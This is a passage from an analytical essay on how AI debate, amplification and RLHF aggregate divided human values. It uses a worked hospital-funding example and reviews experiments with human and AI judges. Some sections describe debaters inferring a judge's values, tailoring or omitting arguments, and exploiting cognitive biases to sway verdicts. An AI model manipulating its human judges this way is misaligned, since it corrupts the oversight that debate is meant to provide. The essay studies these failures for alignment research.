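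In a three-way cycle like this one, each option's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The screening beats the nurses by 50 points, the nurses beat the drug by 20, and the drug beats the screening by 30. The debaters therefore recommend the drug with probability 0.5, the screening with probability 0.2 and the nurses with probability 0.3. An opponent who always recommended the drug against this mixture would win 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.50 of its debates, and always recommending either of the other two options would do no better.

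The total variation distance between this mixture and the residents' first choices is ½ (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15. This is fairly close only by luck. The drug gets half the recommendations because the screening has a large lead over the nurses, which is unrelated to how many people want the drug. If the same three rankings had shares of 45, 10 and 45 percent, the drug and the nurses would have equally many supporters, yet the debaters would recommend the nurses 80% of the time and the drug only 10%. The distance would then be 0.35.

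Suppose the first-choice shares are the original ones, but the 25% who want nurses now put the screening second and the drug third. The screening then beats the drug by 60 to 40 and still beats the nurses by 75 to 25, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The system recommends it every time, and the distance from first choices rises to 0.65. Both debaters also open by recommending the screening, so neither has much reason to mention the nurses or the drug, and the record may leave out the first choices of 65% of the town.

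Liu and colleagues found by simulation that, with three options, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also showed that, with many options, Condorcet winners become rare if people's rankings are random, even when some options are more popular than others. They conclude that this kind of training is likely to preserve minority preferences.

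There are two reasons to be less optimistic. First, real rankings often have more structure than random ones. If people can arrange the options along a line, such as from least to most spending, and everyone prefers options nearer to their own favourite, then cycles can't occur and the median person's favourite wins. The rankings that made the screening a Condorcet winner have this structure. Second, even when a cycle occurs, a mixture of answers needn't represent people in proportion to their numbers, as in the town with shares of 45, 10 and 45.

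### From equilibrium to a trained model

The derivation assumed that the debaters answer simultaneously, but in the vacation example from "AI safety via debate", Bob answers after Alice. If the second debater sees the first one's recommendation, the cycle gives it an advantage, because a majority always prefers some other option to the one recommended. The first debater's best strategy is to recommend the drug every time and lose 60 to 40 to the second, which always recommends nurses in reply. A model trained in both roles would learn two different answers, and the developer would have to decide which to deploy. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements as one remedy if speaking order turns out to matter. Order makes no difference when there is a Condorcet winner.

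Optimal play is also hard to reach when preferences form a cycle. A model that has drifted towards the drug gets rewarded for switching to nurses, then to the screening, then to the drug again, so training could keep cycling without settling. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) found that self-play could settle in at least one simple case. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population whose preferences formed an even three-way cycle. The model learned to name each colour about a third of the time. The experiment had no arguments or human judges, so it supports the voting part of the derivation but doesn't test debate.

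Developers also usually penalise a model for moving too far from the one they started with, which spreads out its answers. Suppose the starting model recommends each option a third of the time, the screening is the Condorcet winner, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1 on a scale where a win is worth 1. At equilibrium, the model then recommends the drug about 20% of the time, the screening 70% and the nurses 10%, instead of always recommending the screening. The distance from the town's first choices falls from 0.65 to about 0.35, but the extra variety comes from the starting model, not the residents.

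The 50, 20 and 30 percent mixture also depends on how the model generates its answers. If a developer sets it to always give the most probable one, everyone gets "fund the drug".

### Other rewards from the same judges

The hospital could instead ask each of the same residents, acting as judges, to name their favourite option, and reward the model when its recommendation matches. The model would then always recommend the drug, because that gives it a 40% chance of a reward, the highest it can get. Its distance from the town would again be 0.60, whatever the residents' second choices were.

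Most developers have instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give each response a single score that fits these comparisons, and the system learns to produce high-scoring responses. Sorensen and colleagues describe this as fitting the "average" human preference.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this average is. They showed that if the reward model pools comparisons from people with different preferences, its scores put the responses in the order given by the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. In the town with the cycle, the counts are:

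- drug: ½ (0.65 + 0.40) = 0.525
- screening: ½ (0.35 + 0.75) = 0.55
- nurses: ½ (0.25 + 0.60) = 0.425

The system would therefore learn to recommend the screening, even though 65% of residents prefer the drug to it. The screening wins because the fewest people rank it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and report the classic criticism that this can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

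The result also depends on which pairs people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version, in which an option's score is its average success against the responses the developer samples for comparison. In the hospital example, the drug scores higher than the screening if nurses make up less than 30% of the sampled responses. If the sample is 70% drug, 10% screening and 20% nurses, the nurses come first. So the developer can make any of the three win without changing residents' preferences. If the developer samples the drug, screening and nurses in the debate equilibrium's proportions of 50, 20 and 30 percent, all three score exactly 0.5.

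| Training reward | Nurses' supporters put the drug second | Distance | Nurses' supporters put the screening second | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random judge's verdict on a debate, simultaneous answers | 50% drug, 20% screening, 30% nurses | 0.15 | Always screening | 0.65 |
| Match with a random judge's first choice | Always drug | 0.60 | Always drug | 0.60 |
| One reward model, all pairs equally often | Always screening | 0.65 | Always screening | 0.65 |

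Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared debate-like training with RLHF in another simulated population. Two of its five members ranked red first, green second and blue third, while the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. Blue was the majority's first choice, but red had the highest Borda count. The RLHF model almost always output red, and the self-play model almost always output blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed.

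Neither RLHF nor debate takes account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less, even though the information only slightly inconveniences the majority and matters a great deal to the minority. Debate would do the same if the judges were the same users and voted for what they personally wanted to read. The result might be different if the judges were instructed to vote for what would be best for applicants as a whole.

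Maximal lotteries have a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how far total welfare could fall below the best achievable level when a system learns only from anonymous pairwise choices. The bounds depend on η, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. For large η, the best achievable welfare is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, but in the worst case it is at least about η times what RLHF achieves. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a better bound than the maximal lottery's.

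### Debaters who know the judge

If the debaters know the judge's values, the equilibrium changes, and both recommend whatever the judge already favours. If a judge ranks the drug first, for example, a debater who recommends anything else will lose to one who recommends the drug. Across judges drawn at random from the town, the recommendations divide 40, 35 and 25, so their distance from the town's first choices is zero.

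A tester might call this system distributionally pluralistic, but it matches the distribution of judges' views by giving each judge the answer that judge wanted. After deployment, its recommendation would depend on what it could infer about the user. It would probably recommend the screening to a user who mentioned an interest in prevention. This training doesn't determine what it would recommend to a user who gave no clues.

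If the debaters know only some things about the judge, the system would follow the majority in each group it can identify. If 60% of residents over 50 put the drug first, and the debaters know only that the judge is over 50, they will recommend the drug to every such judge. The other 40% would get an answer based on their age that doesn't reflect their views.

Debaters may be able to learn about a judge without a profile. Irving and colleagues consider letting agents use information from past debates and argue that this wouldn't change optimal play, because each debate is a separate zero-sum game. That seems right if past debates carry no information about the next judge. But if the same few people keep judging, debaters can infer the judges' values from their earlier verdicts. Hiding the judges' identities and drawing new judges for each debate would make this harder.

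Debaters who know the judge can also tailor their arguments. A debater might cite prevented illnesses to one person and rescued patients to another, and leave out whatever each would find awkward. This wouldn't help if arguments only settled facts. The opponent can point out the omission, but that helps only if the judge is willing to listen. Debaters might reduce a judge's belief bias or exploit it. To study this, Irving and colleagues suggested choosing topics on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring how the bias changes as debates get longer.

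### Panels and learned judges

Replacing the judge with a majority vote of several doesn't change the result when there is a Condorcet winner, because an option that most people prefer is even more likely to win over most of a panel than to win over one judge. When there is a cycle, a panel makes every contest more lopsided. With three judges, the drug's chance of beating the screening rises from 65% to about 72%, the screening's chance of beating the nurses from 75% to 84%, and the nurses' chance of beating the drug from 60% to 65%. The equilibrium becomes roughly 48% drug, 21% screening and 31% nurses.

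As the panel grows, even a narrow majority becomes almost certain to prevail, so the equilibrium approaches an equal mixture of the three options. The distance from first choices happens to fall to about 0.08, but the system would give the same mixture in any town with this cycle, whether the majorities were 51% or 90%.

The hospital can avoid this by rewarding each debater with its share of the panel's votes instead of giving the whole reward to the debater the majority chose. The expected reward and the equilibrium are then the same as with one randomly chosen judge, but the reward from each debate is less noisy. Kenton and colleagues also used vote shares as rewards, but their votes all came from one AI judge, so the shares didn't represent a population.

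Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth and learnable function that turns pairwise preferences into rewards can guarantee a unique equilibrium matching a target mixture of answers. Reproducing population shares would therefore need some other kind of reward.

Human verdicts are expensive, so Irving and colleagues expect a model trained on them to judge most debates. What that model does to disagreement depends on its output:

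- If it reads both sides and predicts the share of people who would choose each debater, and the debaters receive those shares as rewards, the equilibrium is the same as with random human judges.
- If it names whichever debater most people would choose, it acts like a very large panel, and the cycle leads to equal thirds.
- If it gives each answer a separate score and the higher score wins, it can't represent a cycle at all. Liu and colleagues proved that scores can reproduce every majority preference only when there are no cycles. A model fitted to all pairs equally would give the screening the highest score, and the debaters would always recommend it.

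The usual check on such a judge is how often it agrees with people. This might not reveal the problem, because the second and third of these models can give the same verdict on most debates and still train systems that behave very differently.

### Strategic verdicts and changed minds

Judges who understand how the training works may have a reason to vote insincerely. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences because the Borda count does. In the town with the cycle, suppose a quarter of the drug's supporters (10% of all residents) pretend to prefer the nurses to the screening. The screening's Borda count falls from 0.55 to 0.50, and the drug wins.

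Debate has the same weakness. Suppose that 10% of residents, all of whom favour the screening, vote for the nurses whenever the two are compared. The screening now beats the nurses by only 65 to 35, and the equilibrium shifts to 37.5% drug, 25% screening and 37.5% nurses. By voting against their favourite, these residents have made the system recommend it more often, and recommend the drug, which they like least, less often. Doing this on purpose would take coordination and good information about everyone else's rankings, so the risk may be small with randomly drawn judges. An organised group with many members among the judges would be more worrying.

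Verdicts also stop reflecting values when judges reward accuracy, as their instructions may require, and both debaters are equally accurate. Suppose this makes half of all verdicts coin tosses. The drug then beats the screening by 57.5 to 42.5 instead of 65 to 35, and the other margins also halve. The equilibrium depends only on the ratios between the margins, so it stays the same, though training will probably take longer. But if every verdict is a coin toss, training doesn't favour any recommendation. And if one option is easier to defend accurately in a short debate, perhaps because its benefits are easier to count, it will gain support that has nothing to do with the residents' values.

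The assumption that arguments don't change values may be the least realistic of the three. In the town where the screening is the Condorcet winner, the drug's advocate might find a moving argument about the duty to help people who are already ill. If it persuades 15% of residents, all supporters of the nurses, to prefer the drug to the screening, the drug then beats the screening by 55 to 45, which creates a cycle. The system, which had always recommended the screening, now recommends the drug 62.5% of the time, the screening 25% and the nurses 12.5%.

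The reward is the same whether the argument improved those residents' judgement or exploited a weakness in it. The preference shares would also depend on how persuasive the debaters had become as well as on the town's views, and could keep changing as training went on.

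## What amplification does with several people's values

When amplification is meant to serve a whole town, residents' values enter it through whoever splits the questions and combines the answers, since there is no judge to persuade. A large run involves thousands of these small tasks, and someone has to decide whose judgement to use for each one.

### One person at every point

In the idealised limit of amplification, a single person and imitations of that person answer every question. Paul Christiano describes this limit in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He imagines Hugh, who has a machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer questions if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called HCH his best precise definition of "a human's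 enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

Ought, a research organisation that tested these ideas on volunteers, gives a more concrete version on its *Factored Cognition* project page. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who are as capable and motivated as you are. If each copy can also delegate 100 tasks, the second layer has 10,000 copies, and you or a copy of you answers every question in the resulting tree.

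In the hospital case, a resident at the top of the tree might ask one copy what the screening would cost, and the answer should be much the same whoever works on it. The resident might ask another copy whether preventing an illness matters as much as treating one, and that copy would answer as the resident would.

Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, with a different version for each choice of human and thinking time. Two residents with different values therefore have different HCHs, and the definition doesn't specify an enlightened judgement for the town. Another commenter, cousin_it, doubted that the definition specifies a single answer even for one person, because many different machines might fit it. A finite tree avoids that problem because the copies at the bottom have to answer unaided.

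Experiments can't copy a real person, so they need substitutes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* suggests that several workers take turns playing one person. One works until the first subquestion, and the next continues from the notes. Ought (2018) reported seven online sessions in which 7 to 10 participants worked on the same trees, mostly to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Even for this work, participants needed shared norms, such as whether to use up a time allowance or return what was left, and they hadn't settled on any that everyone followed. In another experiment, people took ten-minute turns on programming puzzles and solved 4 of 40 in 281 attempts. Some lacked the skill to solve the puzzles, and some had to continue from strangers' work that contained bugs.

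Ought described these experiments as exploratory and hesitated to draw conclusions from them. All the tasks had right answers, so the participants' values hardly mattered. On the hospital's question, changing workers halfway through could also change the values being applied.

### A different resident at each point

Suppose the hospital sends every subquestion to a resident drawn at random. If five subquestions depend on values, and the supporters of the drug, the screening and the nurses would each answer them differently, the probability that all five go to the same group is

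0.40⁵ + 0.35⁵ + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.016.

So only about 1.6% of answers use a single group's values throughout. About 59% mix the values of all three groups, and the rest mix the values of two.

A mixed answer might still match what some group would recommend. To see how often it does, we need to know how values lead to recommendations. The example below is original, and it assumes that residents agree on the facts and that their choices follow from two principles:

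- **Prevention:** preventing an illness matters as much as treating one.
- **Numbers:** small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to a few.

| Residents who favour | Share | Accept Prevention? | Accept Numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 40% | Yes | No |
| Screening | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Nurses | 25% | No | Yes |

Nobody rejects both principles. The drug's supporters reject Numbers because the drug helps a few patients a great deal, and the nurses' supporters reject Prevention because they want the hospital to look after people who are already ill.

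One random resident answers the tree's question about Prevention, another answers its question about Numbers, and the tree recommends whichever option fits both answers. The answer is yes 75% of the time for Prevention and 60% of the time for Numbers, so the tree recommends the screening in 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of runs, the drug in 30% and the nurses in 15%. In the remaining 10%, both answers are no, a combination that no resident holds and that fits none of the three options. The total variation distance between the tree's distribution of outcomes and the town's distribution of views is 0.20.

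Each subanswer on its own matches the town's distribution exactly. The mismatch arises because the tree does not preserve which answers go together, so testing each subanswer for distributional pluralism would not detect it.

The reasons are even more mixed than the recommendations. The tree recommends the screening in 45% of runs, but both answers come from supporters of the screening in only 0.35² ≈ 12%. So in nearly three-quarters of the runs that recommend it, at least one reason came from somebody who would rather fund something else. The random design is therefore a poor basis for steerable pluralism, because a user who asks for the view of the screening's supporters can't get their full reasoning. The record may contain several groups' values and still fall short of Overton pluralism, because it doesn't set out any one group's case in full.

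### A panel at each point

The hospital could instead put a representative panel at each point and take the majority's answer. This removes the element of chance but introduces a problem that List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the discursive dilemma.

In an example from earlier work on courts, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

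| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the two premises. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the premises and applies the law to the results, but wins if it votes directly on liability.

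In amplification, the answer therefore depends on where in the tree the panel votes. If a panel that mirrors the town votes on the subquestions, it accepts Prevention by 75 to 25 and Numbers by 60 to 40. The combined answer is then always the screening, which 65% of residents would not choose. If the panel votes only at the top of the tree, with each member choosing a favourite option, the drug wins with 40%.

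List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules for turning individual judgements into a group's judgements. The rule must work for any set of consistent individual views, give every person equal weight, and treat every proposition in the same way. No such rule can guarantee that the group will take a position on everything, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its own judgements.

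One way out is to treat propositions differently, by voting on the premises and deriving the rest from them logically. Placing a panel at each of the lower nodes of a tree does roughly this. But List and Pettit see "no independent mark of priority" that identifies some propositions as the premises, and people may disagree about which ones to start from.

In the hospital case, that choice can decide the result. Suppose the developer has time to put only two of these three propositions to the panel: Prevention, Numbers, and "the hospital should fund the screening". Residents accept funding the screening exactly when they accept both Prevention and Numbers, so the tree can infer the omitted proposition from the other two.

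- If the panel votes on Prevention and Numbers, it accepts both, and the tree recommends the screening.
- If it votes on Prevention and the screening, it accepts Prevention and rejects the screening. The tree infers that Numbers must be false, and recommends the drug.
- If it votes on Numbers and the screening, it accepts Numbers and rejects the screening. The tree infers that Prevention must be false, and recommends the nurses.

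List and Pettit, who want premises to be logically independent, would object to the last two pairs because nobody who favours the screening can reject either principle. Still, the votes in each pair are consistent, and someone who finds the screening easier to judge than an abstract principle could reasonably start with the screening. Whoever designs the tree can therefore make any of the three options win without changing any resident's mind.

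The panel could also avoid inconsistency by leaving some matters undecided. With three connected propositions, List and Pettit's result guarantees consistency if the panel accepts only what more than two-thirds of its members support. Prevention passes with 75%, but Numbers (60%) and the rejection of the screening (65%) fail. The tree could then report that prevention matters as much as treatment and leave the hospital to choose between the drug and the screening. That is closer to Overton pluralism than a single recommendation, though it excludes the nurses, whom a quarter of the town puts first.

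The dilemma also disappears if deliberation leads enough people to the same combination of views. List and Pettit suggest that otherwise the group could let one person's judgements decide every question. For a town, that sounds like dictatorship, but it is less objectionable if every view gets its own tree.

### A separate tree for each view

The argument for separate trees has four steps:

1. The answer to a hard question often depends on several value judgements made at different points in the tree.
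2. A person's perspective includes how those judgements fit together, as well as each judgement taken alone.
3. A tree that draws on one person throughout keeps the judgements together. A tree that draws on random residents or changing majorities can reach a conclusion from premises that nobody holds in combination.
4. Developers can still combine the answers of separate trees in whatever way they need, but they can't reliably recover the separate views from an answer that has already mixed them.

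The last step matters most for pluralism because the same trees can serve all three aims. For Overton pluralism, the system can present the conclusions of the drug, screening and nurses trees together, which covers every view in the example. For steerable pluralism, it can return the tree that a user asks for. For distributional pluralism, it can match the town's distribution by choosing a tree at random for each answer, with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent.

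| Who supplies the value judgements | Recommendations | Distance from the town |
|---|---|---|
| One resident for the whole tree, drawn at random for each answer | 40% drug, 35% screening, 25% nurses | 0 |
| A different random resident for each principle | 30% drug, 45% screening, 15% nurses, 10% none of them | 0.20 |
| A panel that votes on the two principles | Always screening | 0.65 |
| A panel that votes only on the recommendation | Always drug | 0.60 |

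The zero in the first row depends on residents already agreeing on the facts. If working through the tree changes some people's minds, the system will match their informed judgement instead of the original poll. The hospital would then also need to update the shares. If a tenth of the town switches from the drug to the screening, a system that keeps drawing the drug tree 40% of the time will overstate the drug's support.

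Training can also undo the separation between residents' trees. Suppose a developer collects demonstrations from all the residents' trees in proportion to their numbers, and trains one model on them without recording whose tree each question came from. When a copy of that model gets a subquestion about Prevention, nothing indicates which resident it should answer as, and it has learned only that the answer is yes 75% of the time.

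If the developer samples the model's answers in those proportions, each copy behaves like a randomly chosen resident, and the distance rises from 0 to 0.20. If the developer always takes the most probable answer, the copies behave like a panel voting on each principle, and the distance rises to 0.65. To keep the trees separate, the developer has to train a separate model for each tree or attach the perspective to every question passed down it. The same applies to the model that imitates how people split questions.

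### What separate trees cost

Even one tree takes a lot of human time. Ought found that groups needed at least one to two hours to split up and answer reading questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes. Even if models take over most of this labor, the developer still needs demonstrations from people with each perspective.

The trees could share their factual work. If a question breaks into 900 factual subquestions and 100 that depend on values, sharing the factual answers among three trees cuts the total from 3,000 answers to 1,200. This reduction depends on sorting the subquestions correctly. "How many people would the drug help?" depends partly on values, because someone has to decide whether six more weeks of life counts as help. The groups may also want different facts. For example, the nurses' supporters might ask about staff burnout, which the others might never think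 to look up.

Sharing also makes it easier to miss value judgements in the way a question is split. If the shared part of the tree is about which option saves the most years of life, the result will ignore a resident's concern for dignity on the wards, even if every later answer is accurate. A separate tree doesn't remove judgements like this, but at least they belong to the person whose view the tree represents.

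They may be hard to spot in either case. Ought describes factored cognition as combining contributions from people "who don't know the big picture", and warns in its taxonomy that a tree can fail even if nobody in it does anything that looks like a mistake from their position. Ought suggests letting workers inspect the whole tree, but it is too large for one person to read. They would have to split up the inspection too, which Ought suspects would be difficult for the same reasons as the original task.

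### Drift from the person's own views

The third step of the argument assumes that a tree built from one person still represents that person. This assumption could fail in several ways.

People can't state everything they value. A resident who reads the whole hospital proposal may sense that something is unfair to the nurses without being able to say what, and a copy that sees only a small part of it may never have that reaction. Ought came to prefer limiting how much participants could read and write, for example to 400 characters, over setting short deadlines. A tighter limit gives a copy less chance to notice what the resident would have cared about.

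Errors can also accumulate. According to Ought's taxonomy, a wrong answer in the middle of a tree can spoil the answer at the top if the people who use it aren't careful. If each step up the tree had a 2% chance of changing a value judgement, and nobody corrected the changes, the original judgement would have about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and about a 36% chance of surviving fifty. These figures are illustrative, since real errors may cancel out or be caught, but successive rounds of training can add more steps.

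*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* lists the claim that amplification robustly preserves alignment among the method's key assumptions, and objects that "preserve alignment" isn't a valid concept. In a reply published in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano argues that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat.

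That is a reasonable answer to the worry that a tree of harmless parts could become dangerous. It is less reassuring about pluralism, because a perspective can change without any harmful optimisation. Suppose a resident asks which option helps the most people, and means to include the staff. A copy that counts only patients has made an innocent mistake, but because of it the system could fail to recommend the option that favours the nurses.

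It is also unclear what the tree should preserve. HCH was supposed to describe enlightened judgement, so the tree is meant to depart somewhat from the resident's present views. If a drug supporter's tree ends up recommending the screening, the resident may have learned something, or a bad argument may have spread from one copy to the rest. The hospital could ask the resident to read a summary and say whether they accept the reasons, but a persuasive summary could convince them even if the argument is bad. Testing whether a perspective has survived is a problem for steerable pluralism generally.

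*Humans Consulting HCH* leaves open whether the system would continue to reflect the person's judgement. Christiano expects that the more guarded the person is, the more likely the system is to reflect their interests, and the less capable it will be. This trade-off could be unfair when there are several trees. If the nurses' supporters are more cautious about accepting unfamiliar arguments, their tree may stay truer to their values but produce a weaker case, and a reader comparing the three answers could mistake the difference in caution for a difference in merit.

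### Whether a group can have one tree

A town of 50,000 people can't have 50,000 trees, so each tree would probably represent a group. This works only if the group's members reach the same conclusion for the same reasons.

In List and Pettit's second example, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker accepts two of these claims and rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority in favour, so a tree in which the group votes on each claim would recommend the sacrifice. If the tree put each claim to a randomly chosen worker instead, it would recommend it (2/3)³ ≈ 30% of the time.

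"Supporters of the drug" could be a group like this, since some may put the sickest patients first, while others may distrust screening or have a relative with the disease. The hospital could divide them by their reasons, but each division adds a tree and leaves fewer people to supply demonstrations for each one. It could instead pick one member to represent each group, which keeps the reasoning coherent but makes the result depend on who is picked.

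For most uses, it seems better to build a modest number of trees, each following a real person, and sort them afterwards by the reasons given than to build one tree for an invented average member. A random sample of 30 residents has about a 4% chance of missing a view held by 10% of the town and about a 55% chance of missing one held by 2%, so the hospital would have to look for small minorities deliberately.

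## Whether hearing a debate brings divided judges together

If residents agreed after hearing the arguments, the hospital would need fewer trees, and how it turned verdicts into rewards would matter less. If they still disagreed, the system would have to handle a disagreement that more argument wouldn't remove. Several experiments have shown debates to judges who start with opposed beliefs, but most used factual questions with known answers. There is less evidence about values, and much of it comes from AI models judging or debating one another.

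### Disagreements about facts

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Each person judged whether claims about the disease were true. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, cited sources and took questions from the judge. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

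| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points, so the gap between them barely changed, from 2.2 points to 2.1. There was little gap to close because the two groups, despite differing in their general beliefs about the pandemic, were already almost equally good at judging specific claims.

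Judges who are equally accurate don't necessarily agree, because two people who are each right 70% of the time may be wrong about different claims. If all the claims are equally hard and the two groups' errors are unrelated, a randomly chosen mainstream judge and a randomly chosen sceptic would disagree on about 47% of claims before the debates and 42% afterwards. Under these assumptions, debate brought the groups a little closer, but most of the disagreement remained.

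The larger experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had 507 participants and used scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Those in the main debate condition read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. One-sided advice did not significantly change accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

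The researchers also worked out what small groups of these judges would have decided by voting. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

These totals combine people who started with true and false beliefs. The researchers say that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, which is encouraging, but a higher total could still leave the two groups as far apart as before. Their results for AI judges are easier to read on this point because they give the groups separately. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, and then tested them on specific claims:

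| What the AI judge read | Accuracy of judges given the true belief | Accuracy of judges given the false belief | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 78 → 85 points |
| One-sided advice | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 81 → 54 points |

Debate pushed these judges further apart. One-sided advice brought them much closer together, but their average accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48%. The adviser was wrong half the time, and it persuaded some judges to give up true beliefs as well as false ones. So a debate or an adviser can reduce disagreement without making judges more accurate.

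Results differed with other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, debate raised the accuracy of judges given the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%, and also raised the accuracy of judges given the true belief. Telling a model to hold a belief is also an imperfect substitute for using a judge that actually holds it. The prompt told the models to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if given strong enough reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have treated these instructions as contradictory.

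When panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discussed a debate, the two groups moved back towards each other, mainly because judges in the minority gave in. About 25% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges with the true belief were more likely to abandon the correct answer than those with the false belief were to adopt it (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% against 8.6% in panels of seven).

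Panels that mixed different models and demographic personas reversed this pattern. The reversal was clear with seven judges, where 11.1% abandoned the correct answer and 27.8% adopted it. The researchers can't tell whether the models or the personas caused the reversal.

If residents behave at all like these models, a hospital panel that has to agree could hide the views of the 25% who want more nurses and make it look as if they had been persuaded. A study of whether a debate changed minds should therefore collect private verdicts before the judges talk to one another.

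### When presentation moves the verdict

Irving and colleagues' central claim, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, depends on judges responding to an argument's content. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much an argument's presentation matters. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some rewrites were longer, while others used technical jargon, contained logical fallacies or relied on information the reader had seen early on.

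Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimated effect of each of the four techniques was in the same direction, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. They also left the opposing side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. In a real debate, such replies are supposed to protect judges from these tactics. However, debaters in training would search for whatever works on their judges,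 much as the researchers' screening did, and they would have far more attempts.

Such rhetoric could also produce false agreement. If the drug's advocate always used more persuasive jargon, supporters of the screening and supporters of the nurses might both move towards the drug, and the distance between the groups would shrink.

### Moral and political questions

Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 whether people could be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments. This is hard to test because an experimenter would have to know which sentiments are mistaken. The closest studies have measured other things.

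In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The researchers asked each model for its view, described a judge who was likely to disagree, and let the model choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the described judge would favor. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not given that persona and was told to be objective, so the experiment shows how debaters adapt to an audience but not how an audience with different values responds.

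Carro and colleagues also found that models won more often when they defended their own view, and that speaking second was an advantage. The first result could matter a great deal for pluralism, because judges who started out divided might converge on the models' values. In every dilemma between keeping the law and keeping a promise, for example, the models chose the law. If debaters are better at defending their own view, debates between these models would tend to favour the law. It is unclear why arguments for the debater's own view were more persuasive, since another model that compared the arguments in pairs rated those against the debater's view as higher in quality.

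Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models debate each other without a judge. They collected 3,272 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and used the 1,000 that had divided human commenters most. Two models at a time each gave a verdict, read the other's reasons and judged again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to look for the correct verdict and not to change their answer merely to agree.

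GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed on 46.4% of the dilemmas, and after discussion they disagreed on 17.4%. Almost all of this agreement came from Gemini changing its verdict, which it did on 412 of 1,000 dilemmas, compared with six for GPT-4.1. When the models spoke in turn instead of simultaneously, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to conform, and the speaking order strongly affected the verdicts.

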